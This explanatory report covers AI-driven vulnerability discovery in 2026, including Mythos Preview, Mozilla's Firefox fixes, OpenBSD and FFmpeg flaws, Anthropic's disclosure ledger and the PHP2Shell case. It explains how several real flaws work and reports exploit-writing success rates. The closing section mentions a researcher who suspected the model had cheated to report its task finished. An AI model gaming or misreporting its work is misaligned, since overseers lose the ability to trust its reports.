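Most easy flaws remain in a program that has been reviewed only once, and a beginner with a good guide may well find one. After 20 reviews almost all of them are gone, so a new find is probably a hard one, which suggests that the finder can see things earlier reviewers could not. OpenSSL is therefore better evidence about capability, while the plugin is better evidence about access because it shows how little a person needs to know to find a flaw.

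Real reviews are not independent, however, because people and tools tend to examine the same well-used parts of a program. Six of AISLE's 12 OpenSSL flaws were in functions or situations that OpenSSL considers uncommon. Rogers told Bressers that most of the curl findings were in old code, and that the critical vulnerabilities his tools found in sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, were in a logging feature he had never heard of. A famous project can contain code that hardly anyone has read, and finding a flaw there may be no harder than finding one in an obscure plugin.

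The best check of a bug-finding tool is to run it on code that other capable tools have just searched. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security were no longer finding issues in curl. AISLE then scanned the whole project and reported 29. AISLE says that within a few days curl had given six of them CVE numbers and ruled one a false positive, and that the rest were minor but valid bugs. This is an unusually complete count for a startup to publish, although it covers only the issues that AISLE chose to submit.

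The title of the company's longer account, Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, exaggerates the contrast. Stenberg had written that Mythos could not find any *more*, and it had already found a curl vulnerability in May. AISLE had also searched curl before, and had found five CVEs by the time it published an earlier tally. Its earlier scans had missed the six new flaws too, unless curl's developers had introduced them since.

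## Anthropic's Claude models and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Mythos was one of the tools that had stopped finding flaws in curl by August 2026. The company's best-documented results come from Firefox, where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the first search.

### 112 reports about Firefox

In late 2025 Anthropic needed a harder test because its models were close to solving every task in CyberGym, a set of exercises in reproducing known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox CVEs. It reproduced a high percentage, but some of them may have been in its training data, so the team then asked it to look for new flaws in the current version.

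After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Three Anthropic researchers checked the flaw before the team reported it to Mozilla, along with a patch that Claude had written. Meanwhile, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security.

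Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which described real bugs. Mozilla gave CVE numbers to 22 of them and rated 14 of those high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the remaining 90 or so were not security bugs. Much of the later argument about Anthropic's numbers is about whether a figure counts all real bugs or only vulnerabilities.

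### How Mozilla counted to 271

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that earlier attempts, in which models such as GPT-4 read risky code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system could write and run test cases, so it could discard suspected bugs that it failed to reproduce.

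Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and a sandbox escape lets an attacker who already controls that process take over the more powerful parent process. Mozilla's system ran many searches in parallel, each on one file. Mozilla used engineers' judgment and automatic signals to choose where to look, and other software to remove duplicates of known bugs. When Anthropic gave Mozilla access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had not released publicly, Mozilla used it in the same system.

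Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. These bugs do not have 271 separate CVE numbers, because Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find under shared numbers. Firefox 150 had three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Their total of 316 is higher than 271 because the groups include bugs that Mozilla found by other means.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw requires the victim to take unusual and complex steps, and a low one is a nuisance, such as a safe crash. Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to test whether a flaw is exploitable. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. This approach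 is cautious and saves time, but it means that the 180 high-severity vulnerabilities are dangerous kinds of crash that have not necessarily been shown to be exploitable. An attacker would usually need to combine several of them to take over a computer.

One bug was a 20-year-old mistake in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. The code enlarged a table and freed the old copy while still using it. Another came from a 16-bit number in the layout code that overflowed when an HTML table had more than 65,535 rows. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. The logs also contain many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. Mozilla had closed that route by changing the browser's design instead of repairing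 each case.

Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times the number from the Opus 4.6 search, but the searches differed in more than the model. Anthropic ran the first for two weeks, and Mozilla ran the second with a system it had been improving for some time.

Mozilla's total for April allows a slightly better comparison between Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and 271 were the announced Mythos bugs. The other 111 were split roughly equally among further Mythos finds, bugs that other models found with the same system, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. That gives Mythos Preview about 308 and all other models about 37. Mozilla doesn't say how often it ran each model, and it had already run the earlier ones in February and March, so the ratio probably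 overstates the difference.

### One prompt, one file, one agent

For the open-source searches of April 2026, Carlini and colleagues used the simpler scaffold described earlier: a container without an internet connection, a one-paragraph prompt, files ranked from 1 to 5, one agent per file and a final agent to check each report. A file ranked 1 might only define constants, while one ranked 5 might read raw data from the internet or check logins. Giving each agent a different file makes hundreds of them less likely to report the same bug. Each agent either reports a bug with instructions for reproducing it or states that it found none. The final agent removes reports of bugs that are technically valid but would affect hardly anyone.

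The final agent runs on the same model that wrote the report, so it may miss the same errors. Carlini and colleagues therefore also had people check the bugs. In his experiment with o3, Heelan chose the code to read and tested the reports himself. Here the model did both, though people still chose the program.

To compare models, the team ran each one once from about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached levels 1 and 2 in 595 cases, levels 3 and 4 a handful of times, and level 5, the most dangerous, in ten. At level 5, an attacker could control what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused about twice as many crashes as either of the other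 models. That gap is much smaller than Firefox's totals would suggest, but it is better evidence of the difference between the models because the surrounding system was the same for each.

### The missing check in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security. The flaw is in its code for TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can report what has arrived. An option called SACK, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of data, so the sender has to resend only the gaps.

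OpenBSD keeps those gaps, called holes, in a list in which each entry points to the next. Three weaknesses together caused the flaw:

1. The code checked that an acknowledged range ended inside the data it had sent, but not that it started there. By itself this did no harm, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
2. If one acknowledgement removed the only hole and also required a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to the entry it had just deleted. This looked impossible, because the range would have to start both before the hole and after the highest byte acknowledged so far.
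3. The code compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. TCP's numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion, and this method fails when two numbers are about half that distance apart.

The third weakness made the second one possible, as a clock can illustrate. Suppose a program decides which of two times comes first by going the shorter way round the dial. It correctly puts 12 before 1, but half past six is five and a half hours behind 12 and five and a half hours ahead of 1, so the program puts it both before 12 and after 1. The first weakness let an attacker choose a starting number in the equivalent position, which made the kernel write to address zero and crash.

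The flaw let an attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections, but did not let the attacker take control of it. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

No single line is obviously wrong, and the crash happens only when all three weaknesses interact. This makes the find better evidence of reasoning about code than the FFmpeg one, where a single mismatch between two sizes was enough.

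### Slice number 65,535 in FFmpeg

FFmpeg decodes H.264 video, which divides each frame into one or more slices, each a run of small blocks of pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes has to check whether a neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, so FFmpeg keeps a table of every block's slice number.

The table holds 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535, while the counter that numbers the slices is a 32-bit integer that FFmpeg doesn't limit to that range. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 as a sentinel value meaning "no slice here yet", like the −1 in SQLite's iColumn field. If a frame has so many slices that one is numbered 65,535, the decoder treats an empty position as a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its memory.

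The confusion dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 code, but it became a vulnerability only when they restructured the code in 2010. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame. As with SQLite, the tests reached the line easily, but the error needed a value that random changes rarely produce.

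Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. FFmpeg 8.1 included fixes for three of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

### What the searches cost

The thousand OpenBSD runs cost under 20,000 dollars in total, and the one that found the TCP flaw cost under 50 dollars. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly 10,000 dollars.

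At Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview, 20 dollars buys 800,000 tokens of input or 160,000 of output. If the team calculated its costs at that price, an average run could have used several times as much text as the largest prompt Heelan gave to o3.

These sums do not include payments to the contractors who checked the results. The OpenBSD runs produced several dozen other findings. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and spent four hours on each of 40 findings, the checking would add $16,000, nearly doubling the cost.

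### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because it was also much better than earlier models at writing attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and donated 4 million dollars to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it announced that members would move into a wider programme for security professionals, which also gives access to newer models.

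Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check these figures, since companies rarely publish flaws in their internal systems.

Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects makes up the second set:

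| Stage, May 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* combined the two sets. Its summary places the 10,000 flaws in the 1,000 open-source projects and lists only 97 as patched. Those patches are for flaws from the open-source scan. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports from that scan, so about 6% of the reported flaws had a patch.

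The 23,019 are candidates, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone checked it.

### Was the assessed set a fair sample?

Anthropic projected from these figures that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws, or 62.4% of the 6,202 candidates. The projection holds only if the 1,752 assessed candidates resemble the 4,450 unassessed ones.

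Anthropic does not say that the reviewed candidates were chosen at random. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the most severe bugs to the outside reviewers first, and reviewers with long queues may also start with the bugs that are easiest to reproduce. If the remaining candidates were confirmed at half the rate of those already reviewed, the total would be about 2,500. The 1,094 already confirmed is the only figure that requires no assumption about the remaining candidates.

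Later data partly address this concern. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates of all severities and judged 94.2% valid, according to the disclosure dashboard from Anthropic (2026). If the firms had taken the strongest candidates first, the rate should have fallen as they reviewed more. But they had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and new ones kept arriving, so they may always have had strong ones to choose from.

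The 16,817 medium- and low-severity candidates counted in May are more doubtful. The Next Web reports 1,726 valid findings in all, 1,587 of them from the high- and critical-severity group, so people had apparently confirmed only 139 of the rest.

The "valid" category is also broad. It includes duplicates of flaws others had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic defends this by saying that a reviewer can only establish whether a bug is real, and that the maintainers' opinion comes later. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

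### Reading the ledger

Anthropic began publishing a ledger of its findings on 22 May. Before a flaw becomes public, its entry contains a hash, a fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the full report. Changing one word of the report would change the hash, so once Anthropic publishes the report, readers can check that it had the same text when it posted the hash. A matching hash does not show that the report is correct.

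Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first figures in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Anthropic's ledger since. In June, Garrity (2026) found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 with public advisories. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce the model.

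Garrity (2026) returned to the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, after Anthropic's first large update at the end of August, and counted 2,736 entries, about a tenth of the 26,153 candidates. Of these, 202 were fixed, 245 were withdrawn and two were marked as duplicates. Another 2,096 had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 191.

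| Figure | May | Garrity's September reading | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's summary | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to Garrity's count of the ledger | 27 | 202 | No count |

The last two rows should be close but are far apart. Garrity found similar gaps elsewhere, with 70 CVE numbers in one list and 82 in another. He suspects that the ledger is "AI-assisted and under-reviewed". A more ordinary explanation for part of the gap is that Anthropic withholds a flaw's name and CVE number until the disclosure period ends, so the summary can include fixes that the public lists do not yet show. This would not explain why two public lists of CVE numbers disagree.

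Garrity also argued that having more withdrawn entries than fixed ones casts doubt on the high share of valid findings, but this comparison is weak evidence about their accuracy. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, because the edit produces a new hash and a new entry. The number of fixes depends on how fast maintainers work.

His finding that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them is more revealing. The flaws were real, but the developers learned nothing new from Anthropic's reports. The longer a finding waits to be reported, the more likely it is that developers have already patched the flaw.

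Anthropic also discovered that many of its findings duplicated others and stopped counting the duplicates. As a result, three totals on the dashboard fell between October and November, including the number of reports sent to maintainers. Maintainers had presumably received reports of some bugs twice.

By 2 November Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the reports before they were sent. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, directly, and warns that these may include false positives. The firms' 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers received. In May Anthropic said it sent reports directly because maintainers had asked for them, but in November it gave such requests as only one of the reasons.

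The security writer Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious. In June he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He had been more positive in April, when he wrote in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favoured defenders, provided they could patch quickly and get the patches to users.

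In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches in November belonged to the 1,596 reports sent by May, only 39% of those reports would have a patch, although duplicates make this comparison rough.

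Schneier's complaint about missing details is also weaker than it was in June, because the dashboard now names dozens of flaws in programs such as Wireshark, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel, with CVE numbers that lead to the developers' own records. The named flaws are still a small part of the total.

### The severity gap

On the November dashboard, Anthropic's contractors agree exactly with Claude's severity rating on 88% of 1,868 findings, almost the same share as in April. Maintainers agree with Claude much less. According to Garrity, among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, the top two levels, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

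The November comparison probably overstates the contractors' agreement because of which findings it includes. In May, reviewers kept 1,094 of 1,587 valid findings (69%) at high or critical. In the November comparison, they kept 1,373 of 1,430 (96%). The later comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority given to high and critical ones. A finding that a reviewer had lowered to medium was therefore less likely to be included.

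The maintainers' ratings also leave out most of the bugs they dismissed as harmless, because a bug usually gets one only when the project publishes an advisory. If those bugs had ratings, the gap would probably be wider.

Anthropic replies that Claude rates a flaw before any maintainer has seen it and without information about each project's rules, and that one project may rate a flaw critical when another would rate it low. The rules do differ. Mozilla rates most memory errors high by default, while curl's ratings depend on whether an attack could plausibly hurt anyone. Anthropic adds that the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take these rules into account. The firms lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised only 56, but their ratings were still far closer to Claude's than to the maintainers'.

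Garrity suggests that better instructions from specialists in rating severity might narrow the gap. He also criticises Anthropic for leaving out the CVSS details behind each rating, without which nobody can tell whether Claude misjudges the likelihood of an attack, the possible damage or something else. The maintainer's rating is the safer guide for a user deciding what to update first, because the maintainer knows how people use the program.

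### Mythos and curl

In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan of curl. Someone else, whom he does not name in his post on daniel.haxx.se, had offered to run it after his own access was delayed. The scan reported five vulnerabilities, of which the curl team judged three to be false positives, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability.

If Anthropic's rate of about 90% valid findings applied to curl, fewer than one in a hundred batches of five findings would include three or more false ones, so the rate evidently did not apply. One reason may be that curl had already been searched unusually well, since other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes. Also, unlike the judges behind Anthropic's rate, the curl team knows its own code and has no contract with Anthropic.

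Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But one scan by an unnamed person is a small test, and it did not find everything. Within a few months, a curl release fixed 18 more flaws, all of low or medium severity and one 25 years old. People had found them in a community effort after the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

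A larger test followed in November, when curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first message listed 45 vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic rated one medium and the rest low.

| The curl team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity or similar | 5 |
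| Real problem, but only a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the share of findings that Anthropic's reviewers call valid. Only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Some were rejected as vulnerabilities because curl had recently raised its threshold for low severity, but 80% of the reports were still ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl had received from others earlier in the year.

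OSS Scanner also found one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to discover CVE-2026-92392, a use-after-free that occurs when a malicious server interrupts an upload in a particular way. In principle, the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg's team rated the flaw High rather than Critical because an attack would need so many conditions that a crash was more likely. This report may matter more to users than the other 45 combined, so an average over all of them would hide its importance.

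### Could cheaper models have done it?

In his June post, Schneier also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that Schneier could not know that either without Anthropic's data. A test by AISLE, the startup that found the OpenSSL flaws and competes with Anthropic in this market, gives Schneier's claim some support.

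In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code behind flaws that Anthropic had used to present Mythos to eight smaller models, several of them free to download. One of the flaws was the FreeBSD flaw missing from the ledger. A function in FreeBSD's network file server copied up to 400 bytes of login data into a 128-byte space that already held other data. All eight models spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

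The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fully worked out how the weaknesses combined, and another model worked it out in part. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes from such reversals that no model is best at every security task, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

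The test left out most of the search, because someone had already picked the right function out of a whole operating system. The prompts also often included hints, such as advice to think about numbers that wrap round. That advice would lead a model straight to the third weakness in OpenBSD. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, makes the same objection. Fort acknowledges it and calls the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve on their own.

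Two days after publication, AISLE added a test whose results weakened its own case. A reader had pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort's team gave the repaired code to seven models, testing six of them three times and one once. In 13 of the 19 runs, the model wrongly reported that the code was still vulnerable. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

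The false alarms matter because almost all code is sound. Take a hypothetical program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed. A model that flagged every flawed function and 13 out of every 19 sound ones would report about 6,800 functions to find the five. Freshly repaired functions are harder than most to recognize as sound, so the rate across a whole program would be lower. But even at 1%, the model would raise about 100 false alarms for five flaws, and something else would have to separate them. Fort draws the same lesson and argues that cheap models can scan everything while a good system filters the results.

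*System Over Model* describes AISLE's later attempt at this, a tool called *nano-analyzer* that runs small models over an entire codebase without anyone choosing the functions first. The tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs it found. This answers part of the objection, but AISLE already knew about the FreeBSD flaw, and a fair comparison would also have to count the tool's false alarms and the time people spent on them.

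The evidence from Firefox and the OSS-Fuzz projects suggests that the choice of model matters. When Mozilla and Anthropic kept their systems the same and changed only the model, Mythos Preview found more bugs and, in Anthropic's test, more serious ones. However, Anthropic makes the model, and Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic. To settle whether the difference is worth the price, an independent group would have to run Mythos Preview and a cheap model in the same system, on the same unsearched code and with equal budgets.

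## OpenAI's Patch the Planet, PHP and the Linux kernel

OpenAI announced its own programme for open-source software about eleven weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. *Patch the Planet* (2026), a post dated 22 June, describes a division of labour in which OpenAI supplies the models, outside security firms run them and check the results, and maintainers decide what to change. The programme led to the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. In October, OpenAI's own security team scanned the Linux kernel with a newer model.

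### Engineers between the model and the maintainer

Trail of Bits, which came second in the AIxCC final, committed its whole research staff to the first phase. HackerOne and Calif, a small security company, help with triage and disclosure, and Calif also looks for flaws. OpenAI pays for the work, according to HackerOne's *Patch the Planet*.

Each project's maintainers first say what help they want. Engineers then use OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.5-Cyber in the first phase, to search the code. They reproduce each suspected flaw, compare it with the project's rules, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before reporting it. OpenAI says these checks are needed because its models still produce many false positives. Anthropic sent most of its reports straight to maintainers, whereas OpenAI says Trail of Bits manually reviewed every security issue it submitted.

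The engineers used the models in a system that automates variant analysis, starting from old CVEs. They also used differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that implement the same protocol. If the outputs differ, at least one program may have a bug. This can expose logic errors that cause no crash. The models wrote the code that connects the programs to a common test, work that OpenAI says used to take weeks or months.

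Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 public issues across 19 projects. OpenAI's post, published the same day, calls the bugs security issues. As with Firefox, the difference matters because not every bug is a security issue. Neither company says how many suspected flaws the engineers rejected.

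OpenAI also listed flaws found by its own researchers, including a 23-year-old use-after-free in OpenBSD that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. It also listed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 found during safety tests. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working attacks, and five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox withdrew. OpenAI says the fix prompted the withdrawals. If so, other researchers had probably found the same flaw and were saving it for the contest.

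### What goes wrong inside PHP

A PHP server runs worker processes that each handle one request after another. If a request hits a fatal error, typically by running out of memory, PHP abandons it and jumps straight to its cleanup code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* traces the problem to this old design decision, because the jump can happen while PHP is halfway through building something.

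For example, suppose PHP reserves space for ten addresses and has filled in four when it abandons the request. Clean-up code that goes through all ten places will treat whatever bytes are in the six unfilled ones as addresses.

The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, are versions of this problem, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026):

- CVE-2026-109618 concerns incomplete memory. PHP stops before it has finished preparing a request's internal data, and the clean-up code may treat that data as valid.
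- CVE-2026-109619 concerns freed memory. PHP keeps an internal record after freeing the memory behind it, and a later request in the same worker may use that record.

Both score 9.2 out of 10 (Critical) on CVSS version 4. An attacker needs no account, and a website built on PHP can be exposed even if its own code has no mistakes. The rating is better supported than many in the earlier cases, because Calif demonstrated attacks on current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla.

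### From a worry in 2024 to an emergency release

Several organisations have published their own timelines. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*, a Spanish news report, reports those of Calif and Wiz, a security company that belongs to Google Cloud. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives dates from the post-mortem by the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on PHP.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
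|---|---|---|
| 2024 | PHP's developers know of the underlying weakness | PHP Foundation |
| 30 July 2026 | OpenAI invites Calif to take part in Patch the Planet | OKDiario |
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several possible routes of attack | Calif |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP | Calif |
| 14 August | Calif sends a demonstration, which PHP confirms the next day | Calif |
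| 19 August | Wiz finds its first flaw | Wiz |
| 21 August | Calif sends a second report | Calif |
| 24 August | Wiz reports to PHP | Wiz |
| 20 October | PHP brings the release forward by a day | PHP Foundation |
| 21 October | PHP publishes repaired versions | PHP Foundation |

The release came 71 days after Calif's first report. PHP had planned it for 22 October, according to The Hacker News, but moved it after details began to leak.

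It is unclear who proposed the audit. OpenAI had already named Calif as a partner in June, so the invitation of 30 July presumably concerned PHP. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that OpenAI funded the work. The programme's rules call for agreement with maintainers, so PHP's developers probably consented, but this does not show that the Foundation requested the audit.

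### Who found the flaws, and how old are they?

Press accounts disagree about who found the PHP bug. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* credits Wiz, while Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, and puts the discovery in the week of 19 October. The timelines rule out both versions, because Austin used the model in August and Calif had reported a flaw eight days before Wiz found anything.

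It is harder to tell who found the second flaw first. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* summarises a statement in which OpenAI credits a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one critical flaw and Wiz with independently finding both. Calif's second report came two days after Wiz's first find, but the published dates do not show which flaw either one involved. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays an article in WIRED, also reports a separate find by OpenAI itself. MeriTalk's summary of OpenAI's statement does not mention that find.

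This was at least one collision, but the two teams were not fully independent, because Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, Wiz Atlas. Teams that ask the same model similar questions are more likely to get the same answer.

A smaller disagreement is over the date of the first report. *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives 1 August, but Calif's own timeline gives 11 August. The guide probably used the date Austin found the routes of attack.

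The flaws are about 14 years old, although accounts of their age range from a decade to "decades". According to Wiz, the affected versions start with PHP 5.4, and Fakti's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability*, based on an interview Austin gave The Times, traces some of the faulty code to 2012. "Decades" fits only the general weakness. Protos reports that Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, said others had flagged it long ago and dismissed it as too hard to exploit.

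### The bug, the attack or the fix?

According to Tom's Hardware, the PHP Foundation admits in its post-mortem that the team had known about the underlying weakness for two years, did not see it as urgent, and debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The warning may have come from an outside audit. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's source code in 2024, and The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that a limited budget restricted the work to the most critical parts. Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025) at Quarkslab removed details of security issues from the audit report until PHP had fixed them. When the report came out, Coopersmith pointed out that one of its CVEs was still unpublished. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, lists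 Quarkslab among those who disclosed PHP2Shell. A connection between the audit and PHP2Shell is plausible, but the audit documents cannot confirm it because they predate the name.

No working attack was publicly known before this one. Wiz's researchers wrote that the chain of steps was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI models had turned an old flaw into an exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the bug had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". The speed of the work supports these claims. Calif had a demonstration within about two weeks of starting, and Wiz says one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken a large team months.

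But the estimate comes from a company that sells security tools and belongs to Google, whose model it praised. One of Wiz's founders went further and said that humans would probably never have found the flaw, according to Protos. That claim is hard to reconcile with the developers' warning in 2024. They had noticed the danger without AI but lacked proof that it mattered.

Nobody has shown how well a skilled team would have done without AI, and Calif's team was very skilled. In May 2026 the company published another attack on PHP in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026), a post presumably by Austin. It also announced that Stefan Esser, a leading PHP security researcher twenty years ago, was joining the company. Austin told reporters that he had used no models or tools that others could not get, and warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".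 If the models were available to everyone, Calif's lead over other users probably came from its people.

The repair was also new. *php2shell*, by the French web host OVHcloud, explains that as a side effect, a script that exceeds its memory limit now stops at once, without running any final steps its author wrote for that situation. The PHP project published full releases for versions 8.2 and later and minimal patches for 7.4 to 8.1. It published nothing for older versions, so OVHcloud wrote its own patches for eight of them.

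The case fits neither sense of zero-day neatly. PHP's developers already knew of the weakness but didn't know that anyone could exploit it. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Amazon was still checking whether the attacks it had collected would have worked on real systems.

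The damage after the release seems to have been smaller than the score suggests, although attackers made millions of attempts. The Vanguard USA reported that the Foundation had seen no successful attack as of 24 October. One likely reason is that randomized memory layouts make a reliable attack difficult. Within days, Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reported that attackers had run code on honeypots, machines that researchers set up to attract attacks. It quoted a researcher who warned that victims often discover a break-in only weeks or months later.

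### What people did in the PHP case

Austin distrusted the first result because he suspected the model had cheated in order to report the task as finished, according to 24 Chasa's *Той спаси интернет от глобална катастрофа*, a Bulgarian article that also relays The Times interview. He checked the flaw himself and worked out its consequences. He told The Times that AI could find such a flaw but that "it also took a person like me to understand what it was about".

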